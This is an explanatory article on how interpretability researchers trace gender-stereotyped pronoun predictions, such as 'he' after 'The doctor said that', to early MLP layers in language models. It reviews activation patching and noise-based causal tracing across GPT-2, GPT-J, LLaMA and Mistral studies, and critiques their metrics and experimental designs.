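# How language models arrive at stereotyped completions: tracing predictions back to early MLP layers

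## What is being traced, and how an internal cause is tested

A stereotyped completion is a next word that a language model prefers because of a social association with some word in the prompt, although the prompt neither states nor entails that completion. In a common example, many language models score "he" above "she" as the next word after "The doctor said that", although the sentence doesn't specify the doctor's gender. After "The nurse said that", they tend to score "she" higher. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained neural networks, try to trace such preferences to the parts of the network that cause them.

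Gender that is part of a word's meaning is called factual gender. A sister is female by definition, so a model that favours "she" after "The sister said that" has learned what the word means. The words "nurse" and "pilot" don't specify a gender, so a preference for one pronoun after them has to come from patterns in the training text.

The preference is also relative, because the most likely word after "The doctor said that" may not be a pronoun. *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models* (Prakash and Lee, 2024) includes a sample in which the open model LLaMA-3-8B continues "The officer said that" with "the accused had been arrested". Researchers therefore compare the scores of "he" and "she" with each other and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. The pronoun doesn't have to refer to the doctor, since "he" could be the patient. The comparison therefore measures an association between a word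 and a pronoun, which is weaker than a claim about who the doctor is.

### From the prompt to the next word

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Doctor" is usually one token, while the models that Prakash and Lee use split "entrepreneur" into three ("entrepr", "ene", "ur"). At the last position in the sequence, here "that", the model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

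Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. A vector of numbers runs through the stack at each token position. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that vocabulary item, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update at position $i$ in layer $\ell$ as

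$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

leaving out some normalisation steps. The term $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the layer's attention heads. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted mixture of information from them, and adds the result at position $i$. The term $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time:

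$$m_i^{\ell} = W_F^{\ell}\,\sigma\big(W_I^{\ell}(a_i^{\ell} + x_i^{\ell-1})\big)$$

Here $W_I$ and $W_F$ are learned matrices and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. The right-hand side contains only vectors with the index $i$, so an MLP layer gets information about neighbouring words only through what attention has already brought in.

This layout constrains any explanation of why the model predicts "he". Only attention moves information between positions, so whatever the network computes at "doctor" can influence the prediction at "that" only if attention heads carry it there. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the residual stream at "doctor" depends only on "The doctor". Any gender information at that position is therefore present in every sentence that begins with those two words, whether or not a pronoun follows.

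In this literature, a feature is a property that the model represents internally. Prakash and Lee use the word for abstract concepts connected with bias, such as "male" or "female". Most researchers model a feature as a direction in the space of activations (the vectors inside the network). The further an activation extends along that direction, the stronger the feature. One way to search for these directions is with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few of them.

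### The account in three steps

Prakash and Lee draw a "feature map", a diagram of the intermediate features that might lead from a prompt to its completion. They present it as a guess that may not match the model's actual processing and that experiments should refine. For "The doctor said that", the map has three steps, and each implies a testable claim.

1. Derivation. Early MLP layers at the position of "doctor" add the feature "male" to the residual stream. If so, swapping their output for the output they give on "nurse" should push the preference towards "she". The same swap in late MLP layers at "doctor" should do little, because the feature is already in place.
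2. Copying. Attention heads, mostly in lower and middle layers, carry the feature to the end of the sentence. Swapping attention outputs at positions to the right of "doctor" should then move the preference too, even with every MLP layer at "doctor" left alone.
3. Combination. At "that", lower and middle MLP layers put "male" together with the grammar of the sentence, which calls for a subject pronoun, and the result is "he". Higher MLP layers widen the gap. A sentence that called for a possessive ought to turn the same feature into "his", and swapping the higher MLP outputs should alter the size of the preference more often than its direction.

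A transformer could produce the same "he" in other ways. The embedding of "doctor" might already contain all the gender information. Attention might carry only the occupation to the end of the sentence, where late layers turn "doctor" into "he". Or the model might have no separate representation of "male", only a learned link from "doctor" to "he". Someone who reads only the model's output cannot tell these mechanisms apart.

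### Activation patching

The main tool for telling them apart is activation patching, in which researchers replace an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run and measure how the output changes. The second run must use a counterfactual prompt, which differs from the original in a chosen respect and leads to a different completion. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure with an example about landmarks and cities. The following example applies it to pronouns.

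1. Choose two prompts of equal length in tokens, so that positions line up: "The doctor said that" and "The nurse said that".
2. Choose what to replace, for example the output of the MLP layer in layer 3 at the occupation word.
3. Run the model on the nurse prompt and save its activations.
4. Run it on the doctor prompt, overwriting the chosen activation with the saved one and letting every later layer compute as usual.
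5. Compare the scores of "he" and "she" with those of an untouched run on the doctor prompt.
6. Repeat for other layers, positions and components.

*PatchLens* (2026), which explains the method to non-specialists, counts three forward passes for each test, one for each of the two prompts and one with the replacement. Testing components across a large model takes a great many patched passes, so researchers often shortlist components with attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation.

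The usual measure is the logit difference, the score of "he" minus the score of "she". It has a plain meaning. Softmax divides every word's exponentiated score by the same total, the total cancels when one compares two words, and so

$$\text{logit}(\text{he}) - \text{logit}(\text{she}) = \log\frac{P(\text{he})}{P(\text{she})}$$

The numbers below are invented for illustration. The patched run is the doctor prompt with one MLP output taken from the nurse run.

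| Run (invented numbers) | "he" | "she" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "The doctor said that" | 14.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| Counterfactual: "The nurse said that" | 11.9 | 13.4 | −1.5 |
| Patched | 12.8 | 13.1 | −0.3 |

In the original run "he" is about 7.4 times as probable as "she" ($e^{2.0}$). In the patched run "she" is ahead by a factor of about 1.3. To put patches from different prompts on one scale, researchers divide the shift that the patch causes by the whole distance between the two prompts:

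$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{original}}{\text{counterfactual} - \text{original}} = \frac{-0.3 - 2.0}{-1.5 - 2.0} \approx 0.66$$

A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that patching this one activation was enough to give the model the same preference on the doctor prompt as on the nurse prompt. Values can also fall below 0 or above 1.

Prakash and Lee use a coarser measure, the share of prompts in which patching reverses the order of the two pronouns. They call each such change a logit reversal. The invented patch produces one because it changes the difference from 2.0 to −0.3. But whether a patch causes a reversal depends partly on the size of the original difference. Here, the normalised effect must exceed 0.57 to change the sign. If the original difference had been 0.2, an effect of 0.12 would have been enough. A high rate of reversals can therefore result from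 either strong patches or weak initial preferences.

The choice of metric can also change where a cause appears to be located. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports results for MLP patching on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, scored by both probability and logit difference. The ratio measuring how much of the effect falls on the subject's last token was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. Claims that a cause sits "at the word" therefore need to be interpreted with the metric in mind.

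### What a patch can and cannot establish

A patch tests a cause because the experimenter changes one thing and leaves the rest of the computation to follow from it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the effect of an internal object $o$ on an output $F$ as

$$\Delta F(o) = F(\mathrm{do}(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})) - F(o)$$

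where "do" stands for setting $o$ to the value $\tilde{o}$ by force. If the pronoun preference moves, the new value moved it.

Probing lacks that step. A probe is a classifier, often a linear one, that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a label, for instance whether the occupation in the prompt is stereotypically male or female. High accuracy shows that researchers can recover the label from the activations, but not that the model's later layers use it, so Zhang and colleagues rate the causal strength of probing as weak. A probe may also be detecting a different property from the one its label names. In the list of occupations that Prakash and Lee use for patching, thirteen of the forty male ones are athletes of some sort (golfer, sprinter, wrestler), and six of the fifteen female ones are in hairdressing or cosmetics. A classifier trained on this list could score well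 by separating sport from beauty, without using any representation of gender.

A serious weakness of patching is that it traces the difference between the two prompts, whatever that difference contains, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress. In their Colosseum example, using an Italian version of the same sentence as the counterfactual locates where the model represents the language, while using a sentence about the Louvre locates where it handles the landmark. "Doctor" and "nurse" differ in gender association, but also in training, rank and daily work. Suppose the model carries only the occupation forward and assigns gender in its last layers. Swapping the early MLP output at "doctor" could still flip the pronoun, because the late layers would then receive something close to "nurse". A flip therefore shows that early layers matter to the preference, but showing that "male" exists there as a separate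 feature takes further evidence, such as a patched model that predicts "she" and still treats the person as a doctor.

Layer numbers are easy to over-interpret in a similar way. The MLP output in layer 3 depends on the embedding and on everything that lower layers have written at that position. If a patch there succeeds, the layer may have derived gender, or it may only have repeated gender information that was already in the embedding. To claim that the layer derived gender, one has to show that the information was absent or much weaker before layer 3.

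A component can matter even when disrupting it leaves the output unchanged, so PatchLens is too quick to take an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information lies elsewhere. Two toy circuits in Heimersheim and Nanda's guide illustrate the problem. If either of two components is enough to produce an output, disrupting one has no visible effect because the other still produces it. If both are needed, disrupting either breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one in a disrupted run has no effect. Real models also contain redundant components. Some attention heads do little until another head fails, then take over part of its work. In one measured case, they made up about 0.7 of the lost effect, leaving only 0.3 visible in the output. Prakash and Lee name such compensation as a limitation of their own study. It matters most for the copying step, where many heads could carry the same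 information and the model may not depend on any single one.

The direction of a patch also affects what it tests. Overwriting activations in a run that shows the behaviour tests whether they were necessary to sustain it, while inserting them into a run that lacks the behaviour tests whether they are sufficient to produce it. With two ordinary prompts, one patch provides evidence about both. If putting nurse activations into the doctor run removes the preference for "he", that indicates that the original activations were necessary for it. Only a shift all the way to the nurse prompt's score indicates that the inserted activations are sufficient for "she". The invented value of 0.66 would meet the first criterion but not the second.

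The experiment shows a component's effect only on the prompts tested. A component with a large effect after "said that" may not have one after "cried because".

### Why early MLP layers are a plausible site

Prakash and Lee had a reason to pick early MLP layers. By 2023, researchers had a detailed account of how models recall facts, and the stereotype account closely resembles it.

Geva and colleagues studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". They used GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion), with about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly. To see what the model had represented at the last token of the subject, they converted the residual stream there into a ranking over the vocabulary and took the top 50 tokens. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, these included "Marvel", "Avenger", "Tony" and "Stark".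 The attributes rate is the share of those 50 tokens that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. It rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers. The averaged embeddings of the subject's tokens scored only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of these related tokens could not be read from the embeddings.

Setting the MLP outputs at the subject's last token to zero in GPT-2's early layers, ten consecutive layers at a time, cut the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while doing the same to the attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. This suggests that early MLP layers add what the model has learned about a subject to the representation of its name.

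Attention contributed later, in the middle and upper layers. When Geva and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to the subject in those layers, the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60%. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one layer's attention output at the final position had the eventual answer as its top-ranked token.

The first two steps of the stereotype account match this account of factual recall almost word for word, with "doctor" in place of "Beats Music" and "male" in place of "Apple". But in factual recall the attribute that attention extracts is already the next word. "Male" is not the next word after "The doctor said that", so this work doesn't support the combination step. Attention heads also did more than copy, because they selected one attribute from many. The answer ranked on average about 1,000th in the vocabulary at the subject position,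 and first in the attention output that extracted it. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose parameters encoded the link between subject and attribute. If pronouns work the same way, some of the association between "doctor" and "he" may come from attention heads as well as early MLP layers.

In later work, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024, *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*) deleted single layers, or swapped neighbouring ones, in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models tolerated this well in the middle layers, but interfering with the first layer was catastrophic. Lad and colleagues conclude that the first layer behaves more like an extension of the embedding than like an ordinary layer. This is almost literally true in Pythia, where attention and MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP layer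 depends only on the current token. Patching that layer at "doctor" is therefore close to replacing the word itself, which would flip the pronoun under almost any theory of where gender comes from. Patches a few layers higher are more informative. Large effects from zeroing early layers are also somewhat suspect, since they may partly reflect general damage to the model. Patching in activations from another ordinary sentence disrupts the model less, which is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it.

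The bigger revision is that the 2023 picture fits some model families better than others. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the factual-recall experiments on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 correctly recalled facts. In most GPT and LLaMA models, early MLP layers again mattered most at the subject's last token. In Qwen models and DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs in a run with a noise-corrupted subject recovered much of the answer's probability. Blocking early attention in these models sharply reduced the number of subject-related words in the output.

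Choe and colleagues' tests do not all agree. In runs with a restored state, they also cut out the layers where the effect was most concentrated. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, cutting the attention layers lowered the effect by 8%, while cutting the MLP layers lowered it by 84%. They attribute this to attention having other routes around a blocked layer, and trust the blocking experiment more. They may be right, but an 84% drop is hard to reconcile with MLP layers being secondary. It is safer to conclude, as their appendix does, that Qwen models use both components early on.

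Early MLP layers are therefore a reasonable first guess for the source of stereotyped completions in some models and a doubtful one in others. LLaMA-3.1-8B, which is closely related to the LLaMA-3-8B that Prakash and Lee use, showed the GPT pattern when Choe and colleagues blocked its layers. In the smaller LLaMA-3.2-3B, the clear drop came instead from blocking early attention. Choe and colleagues tested two possible explanations for such differences, name tokenization and model architecture, but still describe the cause as unclear.

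## Occupation words in GPT-2 and GPT-J

In 2020, three years before Geva and colleagues published their account of factual recall, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues traced gendered pronouns through GPT-2. In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, they examined which neurons and attention heads lead the model to prefer "she" after "The nurse said that". Later studies separated MLP layers from attention, which Vig and colleagues had not done, and found that early MLP layers at the occupation word matter, as does a second region much later in the network. Most of these later studies relied on a procedure with serious weaknesses.

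### Causal mediation analysis

Causal mediation analysis is a method from statistics for cases where a treatment affects an outcome partly through an intermediate variable, the mediator. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin. In Vig and colleagues' analysis, the treatment is a change to the prompt, the outcome is the pronoun preference, and the mediator is a component of the network.

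They measure the preference on a prompt $u$ as a ratio:

$$y(u) = \frac{P(\text{anti-stereotypical pronoun} \mid u)}{P(\text{stereotypical pronoun} \mid u)}$$

A value below 1 means that the model favours the stereotype. The treatment replaces the occupation with a word whose factual gender goes against the stereotype, so "nurse" becomes "man" and "doctor" becomes "woman". The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio:

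$$\text{TE}(u) = \frac{y_{\text{edited}}(u)}{y_{\text{original}}(u)} - 1$$

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the same study, gives a worked example. After "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. The total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. Replacing "nurse" with "man" therefore changes the logit difference, the measure used in the previous section, by about 4.5.

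To find out how much of this change passes through a component $z$, they define two further effects, each averaged over all prompts:

$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{y_{\text{edited},\,z_{\text{original}}}(u)}{y_{\text{original}}(u)} - 1\right] \qquad \text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{y_{\text{original},\,z_{\text{edited}}}(u)}{y_{\text{original}}(u)} - 1\right]$$

For the natural direct effect (NDE), the input is "The man said that" and $z$ is fixed at its value from "The nurse said that". For the natural indirect effect (NIE), which is activation patching scored with a ratio, the input is the nurse prompt and only $z$ is set to its value from the man prompt.

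The prompts combine 17 templates, most of the form "The [occupation] [verb] because", with 169 occupations, for a total of 2,873 sentences. Vig and colleagues kept only occupations that are a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Crowdworkers had rated how female or male each word is by definition ("actress") and by stereotype ("nurse"). The average total effect ranged from 97 to 225 across five sizes of GPT-2 and was 0.12 in an untrained copy, so the preference comes from training. Words rated as more strongly gendered tended to show larger effects, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.45.

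### Neurons and heads in GPT-2

In this study, a neuron is one coordinate of the residual stream at the occupation word in a given layer. GPT-2 small has about 10,000 of them, counting the embedding as layer 0. The neurons with the largest indirect effects were in the embedding and the output of the first layer, and effects rose slightly again in the middle layers. Vig and colleagues found that swapping about 4% of the neurons together was enough to match the effect of swapping all of them.

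The effect is concentrated in the lowest layers partly because of the experiment's design. Replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as typing "man", so at layer 0 the indirect effect of the full set has to equal the total effect. In higher layers, a patch can't undo what attention heads further down have already passed on from the original word. The 4% figure is also partly due to the metric, because changes to a ratio multiply. Single neurons changed the ratio by a few percent at most on average, but a hundred neurons that each raised it by 5% would together raise it about 130-fold if they acted independently.

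The choice of counterfactual matters more for the question of where the model derives gender. "Man" is male by definition. If its embedding already contains the feature "male", copying that embedding into the nurse run will produce "he" no matter where the model derives "female" from "nurse". The experiment locates where the gender of a gendered word enters the computation, but stereotyped gender could enter somewhere else. It also cannot separate MLP layers from attention, because the residual stream contains the outputs of both.

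Vig and colleagues also replaced the occupation with "person" and measured the probability of "they". The total effects were much smaller (7.5 to 12.5 in the four smaller models) and spread across all layers. The researchers take this as a sign that GPT-2 has no compact representation of gender-neutral reference. The evidence is weak, as they acknowledge, because "they" can also be an ordinary plural, as in "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes".

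The result for attention heads comes from a different task, in which the prompts already contain a pronoun, as in "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The two continuations are "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. The treatment changes "she" to "he". Vig and colleagues then altered how much the final pronoun attends to each earlier word. In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and the first six heads their search selected were in layers 4 and 5. One head attended to the stereotypical candidate, another to the words just after it, and a third to the other candidate.

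These heads help the model decide whom an existing pronoun refers to. The copying step in Prakash and Lee's account needs heads that carry "female" from "nurse" to a position where no pronoun has appeared yet. The pronoun-resolving heads may do this too, but the experiment doesn't test it.

### Three runs on "The nurse is crying because"

*Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) examines MLP layers and attention separately in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. It uses causal tracing, a variant of patching that Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to locate factual knowledge. Causal tracing uses a damaged copy of the original prompt instead of a second prompt.

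1. In the clean run, the model reads "The nurse is crying because" and prefers "she". The researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random Gaussian noise to the embedding of every token. The size of the noise is three times the standard deviation of the embeddings.
3. In the restored run, the model reads the noised embeddings again, but the researchers set a chosen activation back to its clean value and let the later layers compute as usual.

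If restoring one activation brings the preference back, that activation carries information on which the preference depends. Cai and colleagues measure the preference as the absolute gap between the two probabilities and define both effects as differences between runs:

$$G = |P(\text{he}) - P(\text{she})|$$

$$\text{TE} = G_{\text{clean}} - G_{\text{corrupted}} \qquad \text{IE} = G_{\text{restored}} - G_{\text{corrupted}}$$

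Across 1,000 biased sentences containing occupation words, the noise shrank the gap by an average of 23 percentage points in GPT-2 XL (a total effect of 0.229) and 35 in GPT-J (0.354). Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer has little effect, so Cai and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time.

Early MLP layers had large indirect effects at the last token of the occupation word, and late attention layers had large effects at the last token of the sentence. Cai and colleagues consider only the first finding new, because the second site is close to the output, where the information must arrive anyway. Both effects were clearer in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, some late MLP layers also contributed, for instance around layer 35 of 48.

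### Freezing the MLP layers

Restoring the residual stream at "nurse" in a low layer also brings the preference back. This could happen because the restored vector already contains the gender, or because the MLP layers above it compute the gender from the vector. To distinguish these possibilities, Cai and colleagues recorded the MLP outputs in the corrupted run, restored the clean vector as before, and then held the MLP layers at their recorded outputs so that they could not respond to the restored vector. Attention could still carry information from it.

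With the MLP layers frozen, restoring low-layer vectors no longer had an effect, but restoring vectors near the top worked almost as well as before. If the embedding of "nurse" already contained "female" in a form that attention heads could use, some of the low-layer effect should have survived. This result is better evidence than the map of the two sites that MLP layers derive the gender association, because it directly tests one of the rival explanations.

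However, a frozen MLP layer still adds a vector computed from noised input, which may overwhelm any gender information in the restored vector. The test also doesn't rule out that the MLP layers only build up a representation of the occupation, which later layers turn into "she". The experiment shows that gender bias depends on the bottom MLP layers, but it doesn't establish Cai and colleagues' claim that these layers generate it.

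### The same procedure in LLaMA and GPT-2 medium

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, traced the first generation of LLaMA models with a more informative design. They added noise only to the occupation word, restored one MLP layer at a time, and kept the sign of the gap. They also used the crowdworkers' ratings to separate two kinds of gender. For each occupation, $x_s$ is its stereotypical gender and $x_f$ its factual gender, both on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male), and they fit the line

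$$P(\text{he}) - P(\text{she}) = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b$$

In the intact 7-billion-parameter model, $a_s$ was 0.235, $a_f$ was 0.320 and $b$ was 0.072. Factual gender had more influence than stereotype, and the positive $b$ means the model favoured "he" even for words rated 0 on both. "Lifeguard" has a stereotype rating of 0.6 and a factual rating of 0, so the line predicts a gap of about 0.21. After "The lifeguard laughed because", the actual gap was 0.15 (26% against 11%). The line accounts for about half of the variation between prompts.

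During tracing, they refitted the line for every layer and position. A high $a_s$ means that restoring the MLP output there brings back a preference in line with human stereotypes. The fit was best in layers 0 to 5 at the occupation word and in layers 18 to 25 of 32 at the last token. The last few layers had weakly negative slopes, so they slightly counteracted the stereotype.

The larger LLaMA models showed a similar pattern, shifted in proportion to their depth. According to an appendix, the effects occur in layers "up to the 15th" and from the 65th to the 93rd percentile of depth. The first phrase most likely also refers to a percentile, because 15% of 32 layers is about 5, which matches the result for the 7B model. The second range is slightly higher than layers 18 to 25 and closely matches the layers that Limisiewicz and colleagues chose to edit.

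In *BIASEDIT*, the most recent of these tracing studies, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trace the association in the other direction, from gendered words to stereotyped descriptions. They pair sentences containing words such as "girls" or "mother", one with a stereotyped description and one with its opposite ("Girls tend to be more soft than boys" against "more determined"). They added noise to the gendered word and measured the absolute difference between the log probabilities of the two sentences. On average over 500 sentences in GPT-2 medium, MLP layers 0 to 5 had a far larger effect than attention at the gendered word, with a peak at layer 5. For words about race, the range was layers 0 to 10. The position just before the description also had a large effect, but only in upper layers.

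| Study | Model (layers) | Change to the input | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | GPT-2, several sizes | "nurse" becomes "man" | Embedding and first layer, MLP and attention not separated | Small rise in middle layers |
| Cai and colleagues | GPT-2 XL (48) | Noise on every token | Bottom MLP layers | Top attention layers, MLP around layer 35 |
| Cai and colleagues | GPT-J (28) | Noise on every token | Bottom MLP layers, more pronounced | Top attention layers |
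| Limisiewicz and colleagues | LLaMA-7B (32) | Noise on the occupation | MLP layers 0–5 | MLP layers 18–25 |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-2 medium (24) | Noise on gendered words | MLP layers 0–5 | Upper layers, before the description |

All three tracing studies find that early MLP layers matter at the word that triggers the association. The studies use different models, prompts and measures, so the finding is unlikely to depend on one prompt format. But *BIASEDIT* starts from words with factual gender and ends in a trait. It supports the general claim that early MLP layers add what the model associates with a word, but provides little evidence about whether they derive "male" from "doctor".

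### The later zone

Prakash and Lee's account places the combination step at the end of the sentence, so late MLP effects there don't in themselves contradict it. However, layers 18 to 25 of 32 are rather late for that step.

Based on the ratings, Limisiewicz and colleagues report that the early zone in LLaMA-7B reflects both factual and stereotypical gender, while the late zone appears to carry less of the factual signal. The late zone's lean towards stereotype fits better with the idea that attention delivers information about the occupation itself and late layers supply part of the link from "nurse" to "she". If late layers only turned a finished "female" feature into "she", they should treat that feature the same whether it came from "sister" or "nurse".

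A less damaging explanation is that, for a word like "sister", attention might write an almost complete preference for "she" at the last token, leaving the MLP layers there little to add. For "nurse", the signal might arrive weaker and get more of its strength from those layers. Restoring one MLP output can't separate the two explanations, because the clean output reflects everything that had reached the last token in the clean run, including whatever the early layers derived.

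The ambiguity mattered because all three groups used tracing to decide which weights to change. Cai and colleagues chose early layers, while Limisiewicz and colleagues chose late ones, partly to preserve factual gender information.

### Weaknesses of noise-based tracing

If the noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings in every coordinate, only about a tenth of the variance in the noised vectors comes from the original words. No real token produces such a vector, so the layers above receive input unlike anything in training. Some of the effect of restoring an activation may come from repairing this general damage.

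Limisiewicz and colleagues checked how pronoun probabilities changed with the amount of noise. With a multiple below three, some of the stereotype remained. Higher multiples could remove too much, such as the information that the sentence is about a person. A component that restores only that information makes both pronouns more likely, so it can widen the gap between their probabilities without representing gender.

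Cai and colleagues' version is more exposed to this problem, since they add noise to every token, including the verb and the word "because", which helps to make a pronoun likely. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that verbs have gender associations of their own. LLaMA strongly favoured "he" after "yelled" or "was fired" but hardly at all after "cried". Some of the preference for "she" in "The nurse is crying because" may therefore come from "crying", and the average total effects of 0.229 and 0.354 include such contributions.

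The absolute gap adds to the confusion. The invented numbers below show how it can mislead.

| Run (invented numbers) | P(he) | P(she) | Absolute gap | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −1.4 |
| Corrupted, both pronouns rarer | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | −1.4 |
| Corrupted, drift towards "he" | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| Restored after the drift | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

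In the second row the noise has made both pronouns unlikely, but "she" is still four times as probable as "he". The gap falls by 0.27, which looks like a large loss of bias although the relative preference hasn't changed. In the third row the noise has erased "nurse" and the model has fallen back on "he", which could realistically happen given the lean towards "he" that Limisiewicz and colleagues measured in LLaMA. Restoring a component that does carry "female" then moves the model towards "she", as in the last row, yet the indirect effect is −0.15. Cai and colleagues report the sum of the two probabilities next to the gap when they evaluate their edited models, which would expose the problem in the second row, but they use only the gap for tracing.

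The location is also uncertain. A window centred on layer 5 covers layers 1 to 10, more than a third of GPT-J, so a high value there could come from any of those layers or from several acting together. The GPT-J result doesn't support a location much more precise than "bottom MLP layers". Limisiewicz and colleagues restored single layers, so their range of layers 0 to 5 is better supported.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda compared metrics and ways of corrupting the input. They ran patching experiments once with Gaussian noise and once with the key word replaced by a similar one, and found that the two methods could point to different components for the same behaviour. They recommend replacing words because noise may break the mechanism under study. They also found that restoring a window of layers together tends to produce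 larger peaks than summing the effects of restoring each layer alone.

For occupations, the equivalent is the swap between "doctor" and "nurse" from the previous section, which keeps the sentence about a person with a job. The agreement between the three tracing studies is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be, because all three took their noise procedure from Meng and colleagues and share its faults. Vig and colleagues swapped real words, but they replaced an occupation with a gendered word and didn't isolate the MLP layers. None of the four groups exchanged MLP outputs between two occupations.

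## The prompt "The doctor said that" in Llama and Mistral models

Prakash and Lee swapped MLP outputs between occupations, then attention outputs, in three open models, Meta's LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-v0.3. They counted how often the model's preferred pronoun changed, and found that it did in most prompts. It is much less clear what the swaps carried over besides gender.

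The paper came out as a preprint in June 2024 and doesn't seem to have been published in a journal or at a conference since. Nirmalendu Prakash's dblp bibliography, last updated on 20 February 2026, lists no such version. The paper is also missing from Prakash's page in the ACL Anthology, which covers the main conferences in language processing.

### Professions, templates and donor words

The 825 prompts combine 55 professions with 15 templates. Forty professions are stereotypically male (such as surgeon, pilot and physicist) and account for 600 of the prompts. The other fifteen are stereotypically female (such as nurse, librarian and beautician). Four templates end in "that", such as "The [profession] wished that", and eleven end in "because", such as "The [profession] was promoted because".

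Every patch also needs a donor, the word whose activations the researchers copy into the run. Prakash and Lee used "nanny" as the donor for male professions and "wrestler" for female ones. With a single donor per list, any difference between "pilot" and "surgeon" must come from those two words. But all the results for male professions then depend on "nanny", which is associated with childcare and private homes as well as gender. It is also an extreme choice, close to having factual gender, because few English speakers picture a man when they read it. A result that held across ten donors would be much more convincing.

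### Swapping the early MLP outputs

Prakash and Lee replaced the MLP outputs of layers 1 to 5 at the last token of the profession with the outputs from the donor prompt. This reversed the order of "he" and "she" in 75% of samples in LLaMA-3-8B, 73% in Mistral-7B, and a smaller share in LLaMA-2-7B.

This is better evidence for the derivation step than the noise-based studies provide, because both prompts are ordinary sentences about a person with a job and the patch replaces only MLP outputs. After layer 5, the residual stream at the patched position combines the original embedding of "doctor" with five MLP outputs from "nanny". If the embedding alone determined the gender, the patch would have had little effect, but in about three quarters of the samples the MLP outputs from "nanny" outweighed the embedding's contribution.

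The overall percentage could hide a difference between male and female professions, though. Male professions account for 600 of the 825 prompts, so the overall rate would be 73% if every male profession flipped to "she" and no female profession flipped to "he". That would suggest that "nanny" is a powerful donor, or that the patch does something other than exchange one gender for the other. Separate rates for the two lists would show whether this happened.

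Some templates also make reversals easier than others. The templates include "yelled", "was fired" and "cried", and Limisiewicz and colleagues found that the first LLaMA's leaning towards "he" differed greatly between these verbs. If the newer models behave the same way, a weak patch could reverse the prediction for "The pilot cried because", while even a strong one might fail on "The pilot yelled because". The verbs would then account for part of the variation in reversal counts.

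Because the patch covers five layers at once, it can't show which of them matters, or whether one would be enough.

### Which layer is layer 1

Prakash and Lee ran their experiments with TransformerLens, a software library by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. The library numbers layers from 0, as does Nanda's *Attribution Patching*. Under that convention, "layers 1 to 5" are the second to sixth layers, and the patch excludes the first layer. Other researchers start at 1, including Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023) in *Bias A-head?*, a study of attention heads.

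The difference matters because Lad and colleagues' results suggest that patching the first layer is close to replacing the word itself. Given the library's convention, Prakash and Lee's patch probably starts one layer higher, which would strengthen the experiment.

### Words of several tokens

Patching only the last token of a profession can also miss associations derived at earlier tokens. "Entrepreneur", for example, is split into three tokens, the last of which is "ur". The MLP layers at "ur" have only that fragment and what attention has copied from the earlier tokens. The first token, "entrepr", contains most of the word, so early MLP layers there may begin to derive its associations, and attention heads can move these directly to the end of the sentence.

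To fix this, the patch also has to cover the earlier pieces of the word. If the donor has a different number of tokens, every later word sits at a different position in the two prompts. The experimenter then has to match positions by role, "said" with "said" and "that" with "that", and decide which donor activation goes to each piece of the profession.

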